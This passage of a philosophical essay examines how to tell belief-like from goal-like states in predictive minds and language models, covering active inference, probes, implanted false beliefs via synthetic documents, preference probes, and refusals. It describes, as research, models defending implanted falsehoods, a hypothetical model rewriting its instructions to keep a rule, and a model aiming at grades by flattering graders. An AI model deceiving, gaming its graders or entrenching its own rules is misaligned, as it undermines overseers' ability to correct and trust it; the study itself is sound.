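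This explains why an animal would leave the dark room, but Sun and Firestone worry that the same kind of explanation would fit any behaviour. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay in them, they might equally give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. The psychologist B. F. Skinner explained behaviour by reinforcement, and when people did things that nobody rewarded, such as talking to themselves, he said that they reinforced themselves. Noam Chomsky objected that this could explain anything and so explained nothing, and Sun and Firestone think self-prediction has the same weakness. They also imagine a "Homeostatic Room" where a drip and a thermostat meet every bodily need. People whose brains predicted only a healthy body should be content there, but most people would still want to leave.

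They then argue that optimism reintroduces desires, because being optimistic means predicting that what one wants will happen. A hermit might optimistically predict a day alone, which someone else would dread. A defender could answer that evolution and learning settle which predictions resist revision, so the theory need not mention desires. That seems a fair answer to the charge of circularity, but the defender still has to specify which predictions resist revision, and that list would serve much the same purpose as a list of desires. In a network, the states on the list would pass the tests for goal-like representations.

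Pessimistic predictions raise a different problem for the view that confident predictions drive action. Someone on the way to a party may be sure that she will drink too much, so she takes little cash and asks her friends to watch her. On this view, her confidence should make her drink more. Van de Cruys and colleagues give a special role in action to precise predictions of the body's own movement signals, so perhaps "I will drink too much" is too abstract to affect what she does. But "I will have a full stomach" isn't a prediction about movement either, and it is supposed to make people go to the kitchen. Whether a prediction acts as a goal must therefore depend on how it connects to the rest of the system as well as on confidence.

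### Learning that the water is unsafe

*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) discusses another of Klein's objections. Suppose someone drinks because she predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water." This prediction has to resist revision. Otherwise, a long thirsty walk without water would count as evidence against it, and she would stop expecting to drink instead of looking for a tap. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, she should give up the prediction at once.

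One could add "unless the water is contaminated", but she would also need exceptions for fasts, hunger strikes and many other cases, including some that nobody has thought of. A theory with separate desires explains this more simply. The news makes her want tap water less and bottled water more, while her beliefs about where the tap is and what it does stay the same.

Yon and colleagues find a similar conflict in ordinary movement. Because the two weights, k and 1 − k, add up to 1, giving a prediction more weight means giving the evidence less. To move her hand by falsely predicting that it is at the mug, a person would have to partly ignore the signals showing where it really is. Yet people correct a reach midway if something disturbs it, so they must be keeping track of both the hand and the target, which one number can't represent. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels of the brain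 may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they deny that this is true of every level. Shea's account of the arm command, which works as both an instruction and a piece of information, could describe a level without the distinction.

They also cite research on addiction, in which people may expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. The expectation of pleasure and the urge to act seem to depend on separate mechanisms. This evidence is about people and doesn't show that a trained network must have the same separation. The problem of the reaching hand applies more generally, because any robot that corrects its movements needs to represent both where its hand is and where it should go.

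### The preferences in expected free energy

Later versions of the theory do keep two kinds of state. Junker and colleagues trace the change to models from 2015, in which an agent compares several plans before it acts and tends to choose the one with the lowest expected free energy. Free energy is a quantity that an agent can calculate and is never smaller than its surprise, so keeping it low keeps surprise low too. Expected free energy is a related quantity for future observations.

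In words, expected free energy is expected ambiguity plus risk. The usual formula is

G(π) = Σₛ Q(s | π) H[P(o | s)] + Σₒ Q(o | π) ln[Q(o | π) / P(o | C)]

Here π is a plan, s is a possible state of the world, and o is a possible observation. Q(s | π) and Q(o | π) are how likely the agent thinks each state and each observation would be if it followed the plan.

The first sum is the ambiguity. P(o | s) is the probability of an observation in a given state, and H measures how uncertain the observation would be even if the agent knew the state. Plans that lead to clear observations score better. The second sum is the risk. P(o | C) expresses the agent's preferences over observations as probabilities, and the sum measures how far the agent's expected observations are from its preferred ones. If the two sets of probabilities are the same, the risk is zero.

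The numbers come from three tables, called matrices. Matrices A and B describe the world. A records which observations go with which states, and B records how one state leads to another under each plan. Matrix C records the preferences instead of describing the world.

Suppose an agent can visit one of three rooms. One is always red, one is always blue, and one has a light that flickers at random between the two colours. The agent prefers seeing red to seeing blue, so C assigns red a probability of 0.9 and blue 0.1. The table gives the results in natural-logarithm units.

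| Room | Ambiguity | Risk | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Flickering | 0.69 | 0.51 | 1.20 |
| Always blue | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

In a simple version, the probability of a plan is proportional to e^(−G). The agent then visits the red room 69% of the time, the flickering room 23% and the blue room 8%.

We can test this agent's A and C as we tested s and g in the corridor. If the experimenter paints the red room blue, the room's entry in A changes after enough visits, while C stays the same. If she swaps the two preferences in C, the agent usually goes to a blue room, so what it sees comes to match the new preference. If she instead edits A so that the blue room counts as red, the agent usually goes there expecting red and sees blue. So A is belief-like and C is goal-like. Junker and colleagues make the same point with an agent that prefers red but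 only ever sees blue. It learns that its world is blue and still prefers red.

Some theorists nevertheless describe C as the agent's prior belief that it will realise its preferences. Junker and colleagues reply that Bayesian theories call any probability distribution a "belief", so the label doesn't settle C's direction of fit. That depends on how the system uses and updates C.

Writing preferences as probabilities can, however, change what the agent chooses. Suppose the agent finds a door that leads to the red room nine times out of ten and otherwise to the blue room. It expects red with probability 0.9 and blue with probability 0.1, exactly as in C, so the risk is 0. Each room has a definite colour, so the ambiguity is also 0. The total is lower than the 0.11 for a certain visit to the red room, so the agent will slightly favour the door. An agent that simply earned a reward for seeing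 red would choose the certain visit, so C, although goal-like, is not just a reward in different notation.

#### Preferences learned from observation

The separation also depends on how the agent learns C. Sajid and colleagues proposed in 2021 that an agent could learn its preferences the way it learns about the world, by counting what it observes. Junker and colleagues illustrate this with a visitor to an Italian village who orders at random, happens to eat spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and so starts to prefer it. She then orders it more, which strengthens the preference whether or not she likes the taste. In simulations by Sajid and colleagues, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out the obstacles.

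Under this rule, the agent in the blue world would gradually come to prefer blue. Its preferences would still guide its actions, but they would also change to match the world, and both scores could be high if the experimenter waited long enough. Besides a separate matrix, preferences therefore need a separate way of changing, such as a response to how good the food tastes.

Junker and colleagues conclude that the theory cannot both use only one kind of state and explain all of human action. A defender could still appeal to the free energy principle, according to which anything that persists, from a bacterium to a person, at least appears to minimise free energy. But if the principle means only that we can describe such systems as if they did, it does not limit their internal mechanisms. Klein draws a comparison with theories of grammar, which can describe a language correctly and still be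 wrong about how speakers' minds produce it. Someone examining a network needs to know the mechanism, because that is what she will edit.

### Goals in the same format as beliefs

Jan Kulveit's *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018) applies these theories to AI alignment, the study of how to give AI systems the goals that people intend. Kulveit argues that if brains work by prediction, it is hardly possible to separate beliefs from motivations. Someone who strongly predicts failure may act in ways that cause it. An AI system that tried to learn her values from her behaviour might then conclude that she wanted to fail.

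A reader commenting on the post replies that standard decision theory has the same problem, since different pairs of beliefs and values can lead to exactly the same choices. This makes it hard to separate beliefs from goals by watching behaviour, but they may still be separable inside the system. Kulveit's own model consists of subprograms that each track something, such as hunger or social status, predict a desirable state for it, and signal an error when the tracked state differs from the predicted one. Such a subprogram needs one value for how things are and another for how they should be, like the corridor agent's s and g.

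Another proposal pictures an agent as a web of beliefs, each of which has to be consistent with its neighbours but not necessarily with the whole web. An action is a belief that comes true because the agent holds it, as when the nervous system responds to "my arm will move" by moving the arm. The difficulty is to say what a goal is. Suppose a robot believes it has a 0.8 chance of reaching a room in time by the lift and a 0.2 chance by the stairs, and it gives itself a 0.5 chance of taking the lift. Its overall chance of success is then

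0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

If the goal is only a raised belief in success, say 0.7, the robot can make its beliefs consistent by raising its chance of taking the lift to about 0.83. It will still take the stairs about one time in six, for no good reason. If the raised belief is 0.9, no choice of route can make its beliefs consistent, so the robot has to adopt false beliefs about the lift or the stairs.

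The proposed solution is to replace the fixed belief with a gentle upward pull on it. Evidence keeps the 0.8 and the 0.2 nearly unchanged. But the pull can raise the chance of taking the lift almost to 1, because whatever the robot believes about that will come true, so no such evidence holds it back. As the pull gets weaker compared with the evidence, the false beliefs disappear. The idea is attractive, although nobody has yet worked it out as a precise theory. It makes goals and beliefs differ by degree, but it still needs two kinds of influence, only one of which comes from evidence.

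In *On Goal-Models* (February 2026), Richard Ngo proposes thinking of an agent's goals as a model of how it wants the world to be, in the same format as its model of how the world is. The usual alternative is a utility function, which gives every possible state of the world a score. Ngo describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal-models as "local but deep". For example, an architect may have a detailed idea of how the parts of a cathedral should fit together without being able to say how much worse one failed cathedral would be than another. She keeps changing the design to bring it closer to her ideal. Similarly, a guided rocket keeps checking its course and correcting its path without scoring every possible miss.

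Goal-models work less well when the goal is far away. A school student who wants to run a large company can't steer towards that goal through small corrections, because they first have to choose between careers. Ngo suggests that people make such choices by trying to maintain an idea of who they are, which would again be a kind of steering. He presents the proposal as unfinished and says he doesn't know exactly what a world-model is.

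If networks contain goal-models, sharing a format with world-models would make them harder to find with a probe. A probe that reads a building's layout from a robot's world-model might also read the layout of the building the robot is trying to create. The two models would share a format, as the shopper's list and the detective's do, so the experimenter would need the update and control tests to tell them apart.

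A comment on Ngo's post gives the decision transformer as an example of a trained network that pursues a goal by prediction. The network learns to predict the moves in recorded games. To make it play, a user specifies that the player eventually wins, then makes the moves the network predicts. "The player wins" would ordinarily be a forecast, but here the user fixes it in advance and the network's moves follow from it. Changing it to "the player loses" should change the moves, so the statement works somewhat like a goal.

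Telling a network trained on recorded games that it will win is an imperfect way to give it the goal of winning, because the network predicts what winners do, which may not be what leads to winning. Suppose the winners in the recordings often stopped to collect worthless coins because they were already far ahead. A network told that it will win may stop for coins too, even when it is behind. If the usual route to victory is blocked, the network may fail to predict a good move unless the recordings include players who found another way.

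## Language models

Language models also learn to predict recorded moves, but their moves are tokens of text. Given the start of a passage, a language model outputs a probability for each token that might come next. To generate text, a program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the passage and runs the model again.

The update and control tests compare a representation with the world. For a robot in a building, the world is the building, but for a language model it could be its training text, the conversation so far, or whatever the model can act on through tools such as a web browser. The tests can give a different result for each of these.

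### Training text, conversation and surroundings

Suppose a language model answers questions for a library, and a probe reads one of its activations as "the library closes at six".

The activation depends on the training text. If the documents had given seven as the closing time, the trained model would have represented seven. Editing the activation does not change the documents. The activation is therefore belief-like with respect to the training text, although only new training can update it.

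In a language model, an activation that represents a library's closing time scores high on both directions of fit. The activation can change as soon as a user writes that the library now closes at seven. If an experimenter overwrites it with "eight", the model will probably write that the library closes at eight, which adds that claim to the conversation.

In a model without tools, the activation stays the same when the librarians change the hours, and editing it won't keep the library open. If the model can look up the hours on the library's website, the activation will change with them and become belief-like. If the model also controls the door timer, and overwriting the activation with "eight" makes the model reset the timer until the doors lock at eight, the control score will be high as well.

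| What counts as the world | Does the state follow it? | Does it follow the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Yes, through new training | No |
| Conversation | Often | Yes, when the model writes |
| Library, without tools | No | No |
| Library, with a way to look up the hours | Yes | No |

The result for the conversation would make almost any belief look partly like a goal. People also say what they believe, and nobody takes this to show that they wanted those words to exist. The blocked-route test helps distinguish the two. If the software deletes every sentence in which the model mentions the closing time, a model that merely represents the hours will carry on with the rest of its answer, while one with the goal of telling the user the hours should try another way, such as suggesting that the user look at the sign on the door.

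Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, treat the conversation, broadly defined to include tools, as a language model's environment. They suggest varying the model's training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can still read. Treating the conversation as the environment seems right for a model in use, but during training only the text can show that a prediction is wrong.

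### When a predictor writes its own text

A base model is a language model trained only to predict existing text. Its predictions seem to have a mind-to-world direction of fit, because training changes them to match the text and the predictions cannot change the text.

Suppose a base model is predicting the weather at a wedding in a story. It gives "sunny" a probability of 0.7 and "rainy" 0.3, but in stories by people the two are equally common. Training penalises the model by the cross-entropy,

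H(p, q) = −Σ p(w) ln q(w),

where p(w) is how often the word w really comes next and q(w) is the model's probability for it. Here the average penalty is 0.78. It would be 0.69 if the model gave each word 0.5, so training pushes the probabilities towards 0.5.

When the model writes the story itself, the program picks words in proportion to q. So p equals q, and no other prediction would have a lower penalty, whatever q is. Training the model on a large number of its own stories would on average leave the 0.7 unchanged, however wrong it was about stories by people. The prediction now determines the text instead of having to match independent text.

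This gives the prediction a high control score, but the prediction is still not a goal of bringing about rain. To test for such a goal, an experimenter can wait until the model writes "rainy", replace the word with "sunny", and let the model continue. If the wedding stays sunny as often as it does in human-written stories with sunny weddings, the model had only predicted a word. If clouds gather more often than in those stories, something in the model is steering towards rain.

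The comparison with human stories is necessary because human authors also steer their stories toward particular outcomes. If the story is called *The Wet Wedding*, its author will probably bring the rain back, and so will a network that predicts text well. The network may then represent the author's goal as a fact about the author and still pursue that goal by writing the text.

### Refusals as desires or predictions

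A chat model is a base model after further training. People rate several answers to the same prompt, for example, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. (On Butlin's account, learning from reward in this way can turn a predictor into an agent.)

Suppose the resulting assistant never recommends a dose of medicine. We could explain this as a desire that the assistant avoid the subject, or as a firm prediction that the assistant avoids it. It is tempting to conclude that the two explanations say the same thing. Each describes a strong pull towards one kind of text, and in a system that writes what it predicts, a strong prediction has the effect that a desire would have. For ordinary conversations this seems right. But the explanations come apart under at least three interventions:

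- **Contrary evidence.** The experimenter inserts earlier replies in which the assistant recommends doses freely. A prediction about the assistant should weaken, so the model should start recommending doses too. A desire should persist, and the model might retract the earlier replies.
- **A new means.** The experimenter lets the model add notes to its future instructions and mentions that someone is about to delete the rule about doses. A desire would give the model a reason to write the rule back in. A prediction should simply change, because the news is evidence that the assistant will soon recommend doses.
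- **A different speaker.** The experimenter asks the model to write the replies of another assistant, one known for recommending doses. A prediction about the first assistant doesn't apply to the other one. A desire that users not get doses from the model would still apply.

A defender of the equivalence could reply that the model may be predicting an assistant that *has* the desire. Such a character would retract the replies and write the note, so the model would too. This is possible, but the state would then have two contents, as the corridor agent's representation of the cheese did. It would be belief-like towards "this assistant wants to avoid doses", so evidence about the character should change it, and goal-like towards "the assistant avoids doses".

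A prediction is equivalent to a desire only if it persists despite contrary evidence and makes the model try new ways to bring about the predicted outcome. A refusal in an ordinary conversation doesn't show that the prediction meets either condition.

### Four standards for belief

*Are language models rational?* (2024) says the easiest argument that language models have beliefs is that they seem to know things, such as the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. The paper uses the familiar standard of truth to distinguish beliefs from other representations, but this standard doesn't help identify beliefs among a model's activations.

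Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for belief-like representation that a representation can meet by degrees. They answer the objection that a language model only predicts the next word by distinguishing what training rewards from how a model earns the reward. Similarly, natural selection favored ancestors who left descendants, yet people track the truth about many things.

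*Accuracy* requires what the probe decodes to be mostly true where we would expect the model to have learned the answer. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does well. On any list of settled facts, however, being true coincides with other properties, such as being easy to check online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein retested a probe whose training sentences contained no negations. Its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

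*Coherence* requires that the decoded beliefs be consistent with each other. If the model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, the probe should also find the belief that the dog is to the left of the cup. Researchers can check this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model shouldn't be confident that the number is even and also confident that it is odd. Coherence isn't enough either, since a probe that tracks what is true in a certain imaginary world can be just as coherent as one that tracks what is actually true.

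*Uniformity* requires that one decoder work for every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. *Use* requires that the representation help produce the model's output, which would rule out the corridor agent's spare copy of its position.

Accuracy resembles an update score that researchers obtain by observation alone, as with the Othello network. Researchers can safely rely on it for a fact such as the capital of France, which no language model brought about. Accuracy is weaker evidence for a content such as "the file is saved" in an agent that saves files, because the agent may have saved the file itself.

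#### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede object that a state could meet all four conditions and still not be a belief, because the model might only *accept* its content, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. A hiker who believes that a bridge is safe may treat it as unsafe when she has children with her. They doubt that current probes can tell acceptance from belief. Because acceptance depends on the stakes and belief depends on the evidence, researchers instead have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and watch what the model does.

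Their wider argument, borrowed from a debate in neuroscience, is that internal evidence needs behavioural evidence. Nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. Researchers studying weakly electric fish had mapped how the fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that these signals come mostly from other fish, and that prey produce narrower ones. They then tested narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

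This is a strong objection to classifying a state from probe results alone, but a weaker one to the control test, which is already a behavioural experiment. Friedman and Duede suggest that many pressing questions about language models can be answered from behaviour, without settling whether the models have mental states. That seems too hopeful for questions about safety. Two models may behave alike in every conversation anyone has tried and differ in the next one, and a difference in their internal states might be the only warning.

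### Beliefs that researchers put there

Implanted beliefs are useful test cases because researchers know when and how the model acquired them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. The claims ranged from plausible news to an inverse cube law of gravity. In one example, cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

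The researchers compared three methods. The first was a persuasive prompt at the start of the conversation. The second edited the model's weights directly, one short statement at a time. The third was synthetic document finetuning, in which a language model wrote documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated a claim as true. The researchers then trained the target model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

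Editing the weights directly worked badly. The prompts and the synthetic documents both led the model to act on most of the claims. For instance, a model trained on the cake documents used 450°F when it wrote software for an oven. The claims also affected estimates only remotely related to them, such as a bakery's maintenance budget.

The two methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the model. They either told it that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, or had another language model argue against the claim for four turns. Models with only a prompt often abandoned the claim, while models trained on the documents mostly kept it, except for the most absurd claims, and often tried to persuade the other model.

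#### What the truth probes missed

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. For most of the claims, the probes classified the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false, whether the researchers had used a prompt or documents to implant it. The probes therefore gave similar results for claims that the model dropped under challenge and claims that it defended. Friedman and Duede would expect this if a model accepts the claims in its prompt without believing them.

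Slocum and colleagues also used a stricter probe, which did better. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and looked for any direction in its activations that separated the false claims from the true ones. They found one for most of the false claims, but not for the most plausible ones implanted with documents. The probe partly picked up a feature linked to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted claims somewhat like suppositions. But the synthetic documents also contain more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and Slocum and colleagues point out that a probe could exploit such a difference even if the model believed the claim.

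Some models used a claim in one setting and rejected it in another. The model that had read about the inverse cube law applied it to physics problems, but identified it as the mistake when the researchers asked it to find the error in a text that stated the law. A single update score would average the settings together and obscure this difference.

#### Resistance to argument

Slocum and colleagues count resistance to challenge as a sign of belief, whereas Smith's definition counts a tendency to lapse under contrary evidence. These criteria conflict less than they seem to, since someone who has read thousands of documents saying that cakes bake at 450°F shouldn't change her mind because one stranger disagrees. The model's opponent offered arguments, which can be good evidence, but the model had been trained on far more text supporting the claim. A fairer test would implant a true claim and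 a false one with the same number of documents, then give the model equally strong evidence against each. If the model abandoned both at about the same point, the implanted falsehood would be as belief-like as the truth.

Another difficulty is that the oven will bake cakes at 450°F if the software goes into use, so the world will come to match the implanted claim. The experimenter can still tell a belief from a goal by changing what the user wants, for example to a burnt cake for a film scene. A model that believes 450°F is the normal temperature should then set the oven higher, while a model with the goal of having ovens at 450°F should still set it to 450°F.

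### A matching list for goals

Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions suggest a parallel list for goals:

| Condition | Belief-like representation | Goal-like representation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, or success for goals | Its content is mostly true where the model should know | Its content mostly comes true where the model is able to make it true |
| Coherence | It fits with the model's other beliefs | It fits with the model's other goals, and subgoals serve it |
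| Uniformity | One decoder works across subjects | One decoder works across tasks |
| Use | The model relies on it in choosing what to write or do | The model chooses what would make it true, and looks for another way when one fails |

The last row does most of the work, because a good forecast would also meet the condition of success.

Existing lists of the features of desire include more than the disposition to act that the blocked-route test checks for. Friedman and Duede describe one that Cappelen and Dever take from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder. On that list, a system that desires p is also typically disposed to feel pleasure when p seems true, to believe that p is good, and to notice information about p, among other things. Only the disposition to act directly concerns direction of fit. A language model might have that disposition without feeling any pleasure, and Cappelen and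 Dever require only that a system have enough of the features.

According to Friedman and Duede, Williams has a separate list of criteria for intentions: whether a state has the function of making the world match its content, whether it can concern distant and abstract outcomes, whether it involves commitment, and whether it has a place in planning. He applies these criteria to the features that a language model uses to prepare a rhyme several words in advance. The features do reasonably well on function, distance and abstraction, but worse on commitment, because a model that is heading for "hat" may write a line that would also suit "cat". Friedman and Duede reply that sensible planners often keep a second plan open. Blocking "hat" would help to show what the model was aiming at. If it then finishes the couplet with "cat", it was probably aiming at a rhyme, and "hat" was only a means to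 one.

### What a model prefers

Chalmers worried that nobody has labels for training probes to detect goals. One answer is to let the model choose between tasks and use its choices as labels. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave two models pairs of tasks and had them choose one from each pair to complete. They calculated a utility for each task from these choices, then trained a linear probe to predict it from the model's activations. The correlation between predicted and measured utility on tasks not used in training was about 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

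Scores along the probe's learned direction changed when the model's preferences changed. On Gemma, harmful answers scored 4.52 below harmless ones, but 1.15 above them when a prompt told the model to play an evil character. The researchers also trained a probe on a text encoder, which represents text but doesn't choose tasks. That probe scored harmful answers lower in both cases, so the reversal doesn't seem to come only from the wording of the conversation.

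To test whether the direction controlled Gemma's choices, they added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. Gemma chose the favoured task between about 1% and 99% of the time, depending on the strength and sign of the edit. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

These results show that the direction evaluates tasks and helps to select them, but they don't settle its direction of fit. Butlin notes in *Directive Content* (abstract on PhilPeople) that we do not know what makes a representation an instruction to perform an action instead of a description of the action as having a certain value. Gilg and colleagues' direction could be either. An experimenter could test this by making the favoured task fail, for instance by removing a file it needs. A model for which doing the task is a goal should look for the file, while a model that has only ranked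 the two tasks might switch to the other one.

The direction also separated true statements from false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.3 on Qwen, although the researchers hadn't trained it to do so. The assistant may prefer true statements, or the probe may partly detect truth. Telling the model to lie should reverse a preference but not a belief. However, a reversal wouldn't be enough to show a preference, because the text encoder's scores for true and false statements also reversed under such an instruction, and the encoder has no preference between them.

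A probe that Gilg and colleagues trained on the ordinary assistant also weakly predicted the evil character's preferences, with a correlation of 0.24, although the two characters' preferences had a correlation of −0.15. So the characters share some machinery for evaluating tasks, but the researchers found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the characters. This fits the idea that a chat model's goals depend on the character it is currently writing.

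#### Choosing without trying harder

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, also made models carry out what they chose. Across 20 models, they found stable preferences, such as choosing shorter tasks when the work was tedious and avoiding questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

A model can have a stable preference for one outcome over another without having that outcome as a goal. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests this by offering preferred outcomes as rewards. The researchers first found out which outcomes each model preferred, such as saving more lives. They then gave it writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told it that good work would bring about a certain outcome. If the model had that outcome as a goal, it would have a reason to write better.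 None of the models reliably wrote better for the outcomes it preferred.

The models were able to write better, since they did when the researchers told them to try harder. A model might have treated the promised outcome as fiction, and an agent can have a goal without acting on it if it doesn't believe the action will work. But harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did make the writing worse, which suggests that the models took in what the prompts promised. The result is fairly good evidence that these preferences affect which option a model picks when it has to choose, but don't otherwise give it a goal.

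The researchers infer that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. Whether they are depends on what the model does. For example, a model that ranks job applicants only has to choose between them, so an unfair preference could do harm without making the model try harder.

### Agents with their goals in writing

In some systems, the goals are easy to find because somebody wrote them down. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that language agents can have beliefs and desires. A language agent is a language model inside a larger program that stores its observations, plans and goals as sentences. The paper's main example is a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked them what they would like to do there, and used their answers in its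 plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker's view that desire requires a disposition to act in ways that would succeed if one's beliefs were true. Chalmers's rough principle requires the same disposition. The sentence about the party seems to give it to the agent. An experimenter could run the tests with a text editor. New events in the town should add to the stored observations without changing the written goal. If the experimenter replaces the party with a chess tournament in the written goal, the agent should start looking for players.

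On the hedonic theory, desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be so, so AI systems would have no desires if they can't have conscious experiences. Butlin raises another objection in *The agency in language agents*: it is not obvious that language agents are agents, since they choose what to do by querying a language model. The model may just be continuing a story about someone who plans a party. Teaching slides from Sorbonne Université describe the dispute as one about how rich a state's role must be for it to count as a genuine desire.

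The tests can't settle how rich a role a representation must play to count as a goal, but they can measure how much of that role it plays. For example, an agent with the goal of holding a party should look for another venue if the first one closes. A model that only predicts stories would probably write the same thing. In that case, the goal is at least part of how the whole system works, even if the language model represents it only as a fact about a character.

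Butlin's forthcoming chapter *Desire in AI* weighs arguments for and against attributing desires to various AI systems. According to its abstract, chatbots seem to express desires, many AI systems arguably pursue goals, and many learn by reinforcement, which researchers associate with desire in people and animals. Butlin also says that AI can help us judge proposed conditions for desire. A language agent is a good test case because it could meet Stalnaker's condition but fail the hedonic one.

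Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious about language models in general. They argue that the models have internal representations, which carry information about the world, affect the models' output and have a structure that mirrors what they represent. But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. Behaviour in games suggests that language models may have these, though Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive. This fits the experiments so far, in which researchers have found belief-like states more readily than goal-like ones.

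### Knowing what graders like

Synthetic documents could also help separate knowing a fact from aiming at something. Suppose engineers train a model on documents that describe its graders as fond of proverbs, and later reward it for ending its answers with a proverb. The model might now aim at high grades and use what it knows about the graders, or it might just have a habit of adding proverbs.

| Model | What do graders like? | Ordinary answers | Answers after it learns that graders now dislike proverbs |
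|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the fact only | Proverbs | No proverb | No proverb |
| Aims at high grades | Proverbs | Proverb | No proverb |
| Has a habit | Proverbs | Proverb | Proverb |

A feature for "graders like proverbs" could be active in all three models, so finding it would not show that a model was trying to please anyone. Suppressing the feature should stop the proverbs only in the model that aims for high grades. That model should also start flattering graders if it learns that they like it, even though nobody rewarded it for flattery.

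A model might also have the goal of using proverbs for their own sake, and in every column it would then behave like the model with the habit. To tell them apart, the engineers could have the software delete the last sentence of each answer. A model with the goal should start putting its proverbs somewhere else, provided it can see the deletions.
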